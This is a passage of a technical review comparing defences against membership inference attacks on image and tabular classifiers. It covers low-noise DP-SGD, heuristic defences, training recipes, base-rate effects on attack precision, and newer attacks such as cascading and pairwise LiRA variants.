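| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary images, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Canaries, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
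| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, ε about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

HAMP leaked the least of the heuristic defences, but still about ten times as much as DP-SGD at the same accuracy. SELENA and data-free distillation were one to two percentage points more accurate than the version of DP-SGD with 91% accuracy, but leaked at least 5.5 times as much. When leakage was measured on ordinary images, that version of DP-SGD looked no better than RelaxLoss and worse than data-free distillation, so the usual test would not have shown its advantage.

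The comparison somewhat favours DP-SGD, because its models used the improved training recipe while HAMP and RelaxLoss kept their original ones. Some of the same improvements might have made HAMP and RelaxLoss more accurate, and their developers could then have chosen stronger privacy settings. Even so, this probably would not have closed a tenfold gap.

### Why such weak guarantees stop attacks

At an ε of 180 million, the proof gives no useful limit on an attacker's success, but this doesn't mean that an attack exists. The proof covers an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy update during training. With a noise multiplier of 0.00625, a record at the clipping limit shifts an update by 1/0.00625 = 160 standard deviations of the noise in the direction of its own gradient. An attacker who knew that direction would almost certainly detect the shift. An attacker who has only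 the finished model, however, sees the combined effect of thousands of updates, and later training may have overwritten much of what one record contributed.

Part of the gap arises because the older conversion from ε to a limit on membership inference is loose. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) analyses membership inference directly instead of first computing ε. For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, the older conversion limited the attacker's advantage to 0.97 (98.5% accuracy), while the direct analysis limited it to 0.36 (68% accuracy). The tighter limit helps explain the gap at moderate ε, but it can't explain protection at the noise levels discussed above, where an attacker who saw every update could succeed almost every time.

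In 2024, Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, offered two further reasons: real attackers don't know the rest of the training data, and real datasets are easier to protect than the worst possible one. They consider an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records, from which the developer draws n at random for the training set. They then calculate a new parameter, which plays the same role for this attacker as ε does for the worst case. In both cases, the attacker's chance of being right is at most

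1 / (1 + e^−ε)

In one of their simulations, most of the reduction in ε from its worst-case value came from the data rather than from the attacker's ignorance. The simulation used a simple private algorithm that chooses a point near the centre of six records. The worst-case ε over all possible datasets was about 28.5. For datasets drawn from the actual pool, it was 5, even against an attacker who knew all the other records. Against an attacker who knew only the pool, it was 2.14, which limits the chance of a correct guess to 89%.

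The simulations cover two basic mechanisms and do not include DP-SGD, which takes thousands of steps. They also use very small datasets, because the time needed for the centre-finding algorithm's exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of records. Lowy and colleagues do not recommend their measure as a replacement for differential privacy, since later releases of data can reduce an attacker's uncertainty.

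Limits on the attacker's knowledge probably explain little of the CIFAR-10 result, because the attacker in that test knew almost all the training data. A low chance of membership probably doesn't explain it either, because each canary had a 50% chance of being in the training set. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) found that attacks become much less reliable when that chance is small. For example, if only one candidate in 100 is a member, and an attack's TPR is ten times its FPR, only about 9% of the records it flags are members.

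Clipping may explain DP-SGD's empirical protection better than noise does. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) points out that clipping changes only gradients longer than the clipping threshold C, while noise affects every record. A mislabelled image tends to have a long gradient because the model fits it badly, so clipping restricts the records that most need protection. RelaxLoss acts on batch averages and does not limit each record's gradient in this way.

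### How far the result can be trusted

All of this evidence comes from one dataset of small photographs, and the effect of DP-SGD depends heavily on its settings. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that DP-SGD defended a different CIFAR-10 network against every attack tested, but with a clipping norm of 10 the network lost a lot of accuracy even at a noise multiplier of 0.1. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) found that either a noise multiplier of 0.1 or a strict clipping norm of 1 brought LiRA close to chance. A developer has to search for settings that preserve both privacy and accuracy.

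DP-SGD also takes more computation per image than ordinary training, because it needs a separate gradient for each record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* describes the overhead as substantial, but Aerni and colleagues found that the total computation was close to that of the least demanding defences they tested. Training the 91% version took only 16 passes through the data, with eight copies of each image, compared with 200 passes for the undefended model. The 88% version took 200 passes, also with eight copies of each image.

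The main uncertainty is whether a better attack exists. Aerni and colleagues knew of none that beats LiRA on DP-SGD when the attacker has only the final model, but the formal guarantee is too weak to rule one out. Researchers who audit DP-SGD have constructed cases in which it leaks nearly as much as its proof allows. Modi and colleagues report that some of these audits used only the final model and a planted image.

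Their own audits also show how much the choice of canary matters. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 10 and used attacks to estimate the smallest ε consistent with the leakage. The estimate was 0.47 when the canary was a mislabelled image and 2.93 when it was an artificial image built to point in the direction in which the training data vary least. The three kinds of canaries in the 2024 comparison may therefore have missed some leakage, though perhaps not leakage that would affect a natural photograph.

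### Rare cases and the 92% barrier

DP-SGD stopped working as a defence when Aerni and colleagues tried to reach 92% accuracy. They halved the noise and trained for 25 passes instead of 16, which raised accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% but also raised the share of canaries identified from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this version and leaked less, although more than half of its canaries were still identified.

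They suggest that this may reflect a limit on any defence, citing Vitaly Feldman's 2020 proof that when data contain many rare kinds of cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

Suppose 500 rare kinds of pictures, such as hairless cats, each make up one in 50,000 photographs. A training set of 50,000 then contains about one picture of each kind. A model that learns the label of its only hairless cat can recognise the next one, while a model that ignores single examples may label it a dog. Ignoring all 500 kinds could lower accuracy by up to one percentage point, because together they make up 1% of new photographs.

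But if one picture teaches the model to recognise hairless cats, the model will treat that picture differently from a model trained without it, and LiRA detects this difference. Training also can't directly distinguish a rare but correct label from a wrong one, so a model that learns the hairless cat may learn the mislabelled canaries too.

Feldman's proof does not establish where the limit lies for CIFAR-10, and Aerni and colleagues leave open whether high accuracy and strong privacy are incompatible on that dataset. The argument is also weaker when public data are available, because a model could learn about hairless cats from public photographs instead of a private one.

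### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, tested DP-SGD on four datasets. Both the target and the 64 shadow models used it. The table shows test accuracy, followed by the best attack's TPR at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Dataset | No noise | Noise multiplier 0.01 | Noise multiplier 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1%, 15.6% | 71.6%, 4.9% | 54.1%, 1.3% |
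| CIFAR-100 | 40.0%, 9.3% | 27.7%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 1.2% |
| Location | 66.4%, 15.3% | 64.6%, 8.4% | 7.1%, 1.5% |
| Purchase | 89.6%, 2.1% | 87.3%, 1.7% | 77.3%, 1.2% |

At a noise multiplier of 0.01, ε was above 100,000 on every dataset, too large for a meaningful guarantee. Leakage still fell by about two thirds on the two image datasets and by almost half on Location, which supports the main finding beyond CIFAR-10. The effect on accuracy varied, with CIFAR-100 losing 12 points. Purchase had little leakage to remove. A multiplier of 1.0 lowered ε to between 5.7 and 8.9 and nearly stopped the attacks, but it ruined the Location and CIFAR-100 models. The leakage results are averages over ordinary records, so they don't show how well a multiplier of 0.01 protects the most exposed ones.

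Tests on other kinds of models found a similar trade-off. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that more noise consistently weakened attacks on a forecasting model but made its forecasts worse. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined how many times a text must appear in the training data before an attacker is likely to extract it. Clipping alone raised this number from 10 to 50 for one model but helped other models less. Adding noise protected the texts much more consistently but reduced the models' usefulness further.

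*DIME* (2026) trained image generators on 1,000 photographs of faces with ε at 1, 4 and 10. Five attacks fell to near chance at all three settings. Even an ε of 10 is far smaller than that of the CIFAR-10 models, so the result provides little evidence about training with almost no noise.

Modi and colleagues tested a possible rival to low-noise DP-SGD. Their defence repeatedly removes the training records with the largest gradients, and they can add it to DP-SGD without weakening the proof. They reproduced the attack on HAMP and again identified 28.5% of mislabelled canaries. The same attack identified only 0.95% when they used their filter without DP-SGD noise. But this attack uses only labels, and the filtered model still returns its real confidence scores, so LiRA might do better. Filtering also discards unusual records, up to 10% of the training data in their main experiments, and these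 may include the rare cases that Feldman argues a model needs.

Low-noise DP-SGD does not protect against every privacy attack. *Robust Privacy* (2026) used it with ε between 3 million and 115 million in a study of model inversion, which reconstructs inputs from a model's outputs. Inversion can exploit the general relationship between inputs and outputs, and more noise would mainly reduce the model's accuracy without directly removing that relationship.

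## Ordinary measures against overfitting, and how strong real attackers are

Most developers try to prevent overfitting whether or not they care about privacy, because a model that memorises its training data usually does worse on new data. Some researchers argue that these efforts already protect people well enough against realistic attackers, and that few developers therefore need DP-SGD or a specialised defence.

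Besides early stopping, four measures are common:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the model can't rely on a few units to remember a record.
- Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In the simplest training methods, it is equivalent to L2 regularisation.
- Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of each record, such as shifted or mirrored pictures.
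- Transfer learning starts from a model that has already learned from another dataset, usually a public one, and adapts it to the private records.

### The 2021 comparison

Choquette-Choo and colleagues applied these measures at various strengths to CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images. With most of the measures, the gap attack was still right at least 60% of the time. Only strong L2 regularisation and DP-SGD consistently made the attacks less successful, and both greatly reduced test accuracy.

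Transfer learning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 gave a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage. When only the last layer was retrained, no attack did better than the gap attack, probably because a single layer has little capacity to memorise. Retraining the whole network increased both accuracy and leakage. Combining transfer learning with DP-SGD gave the best trade-off, reducing leakage with little loss of accuracy.

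Data augmentation could make a model more vulnerable to attackers who queried similarly altered copies. This happened even with a much stronger training recipe, which combines flips, shifts, blanked-out patches and weight decay and can reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When training used all of these, an attack that queried 1,000 altered copies of each picture did at least as well as the attack on confidence scores. Even the gap attack improved, because training accuracy rose more than test accuracy.

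### Testing LiRA on better-trained models

The case for ordinary measures became much stronger in 2026. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and two colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated LiRA's strength in four ways:

- They attacked models that were far too confident about their training data.
- They set the attack's threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do.
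- They assumed that half of all candidates were members.
- They rarely checked whether the attack would identify the same records if the models were trained again.

To test the effect of training, they compared up to three training recipes on each of four datasets. For each recipe, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data. Each model was the target once, with the other 255 as shadow models, so the attacker always knew the recipe.

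The original training recipe, taken from the 2021 LiRA paper, uses flips, crops, blanked-out patches and mild weight decay. The stronger recipe for images doubles the weight decay, adds 10% dropout, and replaces the blanked-out patches with rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. For the Purchase100 shopping data, the stronger recipe uses 50% dropout and doubles the weight decay. The transfer recipe adapts a network trained on ImageNet, using similar image alterations and more dropout and weight decay.

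LiRA can estimate the spread of scores separately for each record or use one estimate for all. The table shows test accuracy, followed by the TPR at 0.1% FPR of whichever version did better:

| Dataset | Original recipe | Stronger recipe | Transfer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6%, 10.3% | 94.1%, 3.5% | 97.0%, 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.3%, 15.8% | 68.2%, 3.1% | 83.6%, 2.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.7%, 0.3% | not tested | 98.9%, 0.2% |
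| Purchase100 | 94.9%, 4.5% | 93.2%, 0.8% | not tested |

The stronger recipe cut leakage to between a third and a fifth of its original level and never lowered accuracy by more than two points. Transfer learning reduced leakage further and made the models more accurate. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues report a twentyfold reduction on CIFAR-10 with transfer learning, but this compares the same version of LiRA before and after. The reduction would be twelvefold for an attacker who used the better version in each case.

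The transfer recipe also uses a different network for CIFAR-10, but this explains little of the improvement. When the original network was kept and training started from its ImageNet version, LiRA with separate estimates found 0.8% of members, compared with 2.7% under the stronger recipe without transfer learning.

They also tested the measures separately on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. All of these models trained on flipped and cropped pictures with at least mild weight decay, except where the table gives a higher amount:

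| Further measures | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 8.5% |
| Blanked-out patches | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| Blanked-out patches, 25% dropout | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| Blanked-out patches, 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Blanked-out patches, 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Blanked-out patches, 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Rotation, colour changes, CutMix | 93.7% | 1.9% |
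| Rotation, colour changes, CutMix, 10% dropout, double weight decay | 93.2% | 1.2% |

Varied augmentation improved privacy the most, with the fewest drawbacks. This seems to contradict the 2021 results, but the 2026 models had about ten times as many training images and more varied augmentation. A model that rarely receives the same version of an image twice has less chance to memorise any one version.

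The attack also matched the training less closely, because LiRA queried 18 flipped and shifted copies of each picture, while the stronger recipe also trains on rotated, recoloured and blended ones. The 2021 results suggest that an attacker who queried such copies might recover some of the lost signal.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues suggest dividing the average test loss by the average training loss as a simple check for leakage that doesn't require an attack. The original CIFAR-10 recipe had a ratio of 71, although its training and test accuracies differed by only six points. The stronger recipe brought the ratio down to 1.9. Across 41 training configurations, a higher ratio generally meant more leakage (rank correlation 0.78).

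The check is only a rough guide. The original Purchase100 model had a ratio of 1.7 but leaked more than the CIFAR-10 model with a ratio of 1.9. A low ratio can mean that the model has learned very little, as with the most extreme weight decay in the table. Because the check compares two averages, it can also miss a few badly exposed records.

### Base rates

Even a successful attack can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. If π is the base rate, the share of candidates who are members, the attack's precision is

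precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 0.1%, and the attacker tries it on 100,000 people:

| Members among the candidates | Members correctly identified | Non-members wrongly accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one in two) | 2,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 10,000 (one in ten) | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 1,000 (one in a hundred) | 40 | 99 | 29% |

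The model leaks equally in all three cases, but the attacker's conclusions are much weaker when members are rare. At a base rate of one in a hundred, most of the people the attacker flags as members were never in the data. Still, being flagged raises the probability that someone is a member from 1% to 29%, which may be enough to prompt an insurer or a stalker to look further.

An attacker can also make fewer accusations by requiring stronger evidence for each. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at a target FPR of 0.001%. Each model had only about 25,000 non-members, so this rate allows 0.25 false accusations. If the evaluator sets the threshold on the target's own data, the threshold must therefore exclude every non-member, and precision is 100% by construction.

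They instead used the median of the thresholds that would have worked on the shadow models. These are the results for the more precise version of LiRA:

| Recipe | Members identified | Precision, one in two | Precision, one in ten | Precision, one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger | 0.6% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Transfer | 0.08% | 97.2% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

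The attack identified fewer members and was less reliable on the better-trained models, and its precision varied widely between targets. With the stronger recipe, it would still identify about 160 of 25,000 members, and four out of five identifications would be correct even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member.

The objection about thresholds matters mainly at such strict settings. With the same version of LiRA and a target FPR of 0.1%, thresholds from the shadow models gave an average FPR of 0.103% on the models trained with the stronger recipe. Tests that report TPR at 0.1% FPR therefore gain little from setting the threshold on the target model.

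### Which records stay exposed after retraining

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times with the stronger recipe, changing only the random choices in training, to test whether LiRA identifies the same records each time. They counted an image as vulnerable in a run if LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At a target FPR of 0.001%, 4,833 images were vulnerable in some run but only 367 in all twelve.

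This test makes the results look especially unstable, because a single detection in 128 models is enough to count. Ranking the images by how strongly their scores differed between members and non-members gave steadier results. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed images. Most images that dropped out of the top 1% in another run stayed close to it, with about 90% still in the top 6%. The most exposed image was one of the same four in every run.

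The instability makes it hard for a developer to find the vulnerable records in a single test and protect only those. It does not help someone whose record is exposed in the model that the developer releases. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that variation between runs does not mean a particular released model is safe.

### The argument that membership inference is a weak threat

Three of the same four researchers made a broader argument in their critical review of March 2026. Jebreel and colleagues examined 13 well-known attacks on a total of 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They set four conditions for an effective attack:

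- The target's training accuracy is no more than ten points above its test accuracy.
- The target's test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
- The attack's precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack is cheap enough for a realistic attacker.

None of the 61 combinations met all four conditions. Of the 37 for which the accuracy gap could be calculated, 27 used overfitted targets, and only seven used targets that met the first two conditions. The attack was precise enough in 16 of the 61 combinations.

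These counts show that researchers have mostly tested attacks on poor models, not that the attacks would fail on good ones. The experiments with better training recipes are stronger evidence on that question because they measured what happens when the target model improves.

The cost condition is also too strict for small models. The review classes any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost, and calls LiRA unaffordable in most realistic settings. Yet Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained all 256 of their CIFAR-10 models in about 29 hours on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Cost is a much stronger objection to such attacks on large language models, where training even one copy can cost millions of dollars.

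The review also describes a "membership paradox". If a dataset covers only part of a population, an attacker can't be sure that a matching record belongs to the victim, because someone else may share the same details. If it covers everyone, the attacker already knows that the victim is a member. Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference therefore can't reveal with certainty anything new about a person.

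The first half of this argument depends on how much the attacker knows. Many people have the same age and postcode, but hardly any two people have the same chest X-ray or long list of hospital procedures. An attacker who has such a record and finds that a model for HIV patients was trained on it has learned that the person has HIV, even if the dataset covers only a small share of all HIV patients. The argument is stronger when the attacker knows only a few common facts.

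Jebreel and colleagues conclude that regulators may be overestimating the risks of predictive models and could relax some requirements. They advise developers to check first whether the data could reveal anything sensitive. If it could, they recommend combining measures against overfitting with changes to the data, such as training on a sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones.

### People who are easier to identify

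The strongest reply is that averages can hide the most exposed people, as canary tests of HAMP and RelaxLoss showed. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues did not use canaries, so the 3.5% they measured for the stronger recipe could also hide much higher leakage for some records.

Their repeated runs suggest that it does. The overlaps they report between pairs of runs imply that, in a typical run, LiRA recognised about 120 of the 50,000 images in at least half of the models trained on them and never falsely flagged them in the 128 models trained without them. All of these models used the stronger recipe. The group of images changed from run to run, but if some false positives are allowed, 17 images reached the same detection rate in all twelve runs.

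Low base rates protect such records much less. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 image in the 2024 measurement with 20,000 models, the TPR was 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. If this image had only a 1% chance of being in the training data, an accusation would still be right 91% of the time. For an ordinary image with a TPR of 4%, it would be right 29% of the time, as in the earlier example.

An attacker may also know things that raise the base rate. If the hospital that trained a model treated one in a hundred of a city's residents, the base rate for a randomly chosen resident is 1%. But an attacker who knows that the victim spent a week in one of the city's two hospitals might start from 50%, and the same accusation would then be right 98% of the time. A colleague, relative or former partner is more likely to have such knowledge than a stranger testing thousands of records.

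Ordinary measures may also work less well outside benchmark datasets. The conditions that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues name are small or unbalanced datasets, differences between members and non-members in source or date, and attackers with access to the model's internals. Datasets on rare diseases are often small, and membership in them is especially sensitive. Transfer learning helps with small datasets only if a suitable starting model exists. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, but a hospital may not find a pretraining dataset that close to its own data.

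### Attacks that use other records

Attacks are still improving. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, introduces two new ones. The cascading attack tests many candidates together. If two photographs show almost the same bird and the first is in the training data, the target will also be more confident about the second, and LiRA may be unable to tell whether the second is a member too. The cascading attack first runs LiRA and selects the most confidently classified records. It then trains new shadow models on data that includes all the likely members and none of the likely non-members, so that they resemble the target more closely, and attacks the remaining records again. After up to ten rounds, the TPR at 0.1% FPR rose from 8.5% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100. The attack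 took about six times as long as LiRA on CIFAR-10, and it needs many candidates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it found 0.77% of members at an FPR of 0.001% when it tested 60,000 records together, but 0.27% in groups of 100 and 0.12% one at a time.

The proxy attack, like the offline version of LiRA, uses shadow models trained in advance without the victim's record. Du and colleagues estimate the scores that record would have had as a member from the scores of proxies, which are similar records in the shadow models' training data, such as the ten pictures most like the victim's. On CIFAR-10, the attack found 3.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for the offline version of LiRA and 2.6% for the best earlier attack. It was weaker when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the target's. The target models in these comparisons used weight decay and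 data augmentation but still overfitted. One CIFAR-100 model had 92% accuracy on its training images and 66% on new ones.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, September 2026) proposed an attack that compares the victim's record with many records known to be non-members. The attack computes LiRA's likelihood ratio for each record and turns every comparison into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the victim's record were also a non-member. It then averages tan(π(0.5 − p)) over all the comparisons. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing, 0.01 adds about 32 and 0.001 adds about 318, so a few very strong comparisons can decide the result. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 16.8% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, compared with 12.7% for the best earlier attack, but on CIFAR-10 the figures were 4.5% and 4.4%. The main comparison of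 attacks used no specialised defence, and half the candidates were members.

This attack also partly answers the objection about thresholds. Niu and colleagues calculate the threshold from the chosen FPR with a formula, without using the target's training data. For an FPR of 0.1%, the average must exceed about 318. The formula is approximate, but in their tests the attack produced fewer false positives than the chosen rate allowed.

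So far, better training has changed the results more than better attacks have. The cascading attack raised LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 by about 15%, while the transfer recipe lowered it by more than 90%. These figures come from different experiments, and an attack designed for models trained with the stronger or transfer recipe might gain more.

### Disagreements about facts and about whom to protect

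Experiments could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could put mislabelled canaries in the training data of models that use the stronger recipe, attack the models with rotated and blended copies of the canaries, and compare the leakage with that of low-noise DP-SGD at the same accuracy. Other factual questions have different answers for each model, because the base rate depends on whose data the developer collected and an attacker's chances depend on whether similar data is available elsewhere.

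Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision because they want to rule out plausible deniability, a person's ability to say that the accusation may be false. That standard is sensible in court, but an employer who suspects an illness may act on much weaker evidence. A TPR of 0.8% may reassure someone who cares about the total number of people identified, but not someone who thinks every patient is owed protection.

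Jebreel and colleagues warn that losing even one point of accuracy can have serious consequences in medicine, especially for the diagnosis of rare diseases. That loss would affect future patients, while the privacy risk falls on the patients whose records trained the model. A hospital can estimate both, but it still has to decide how many extra diagnostic errors to accept to keep a few past patients from being identified.
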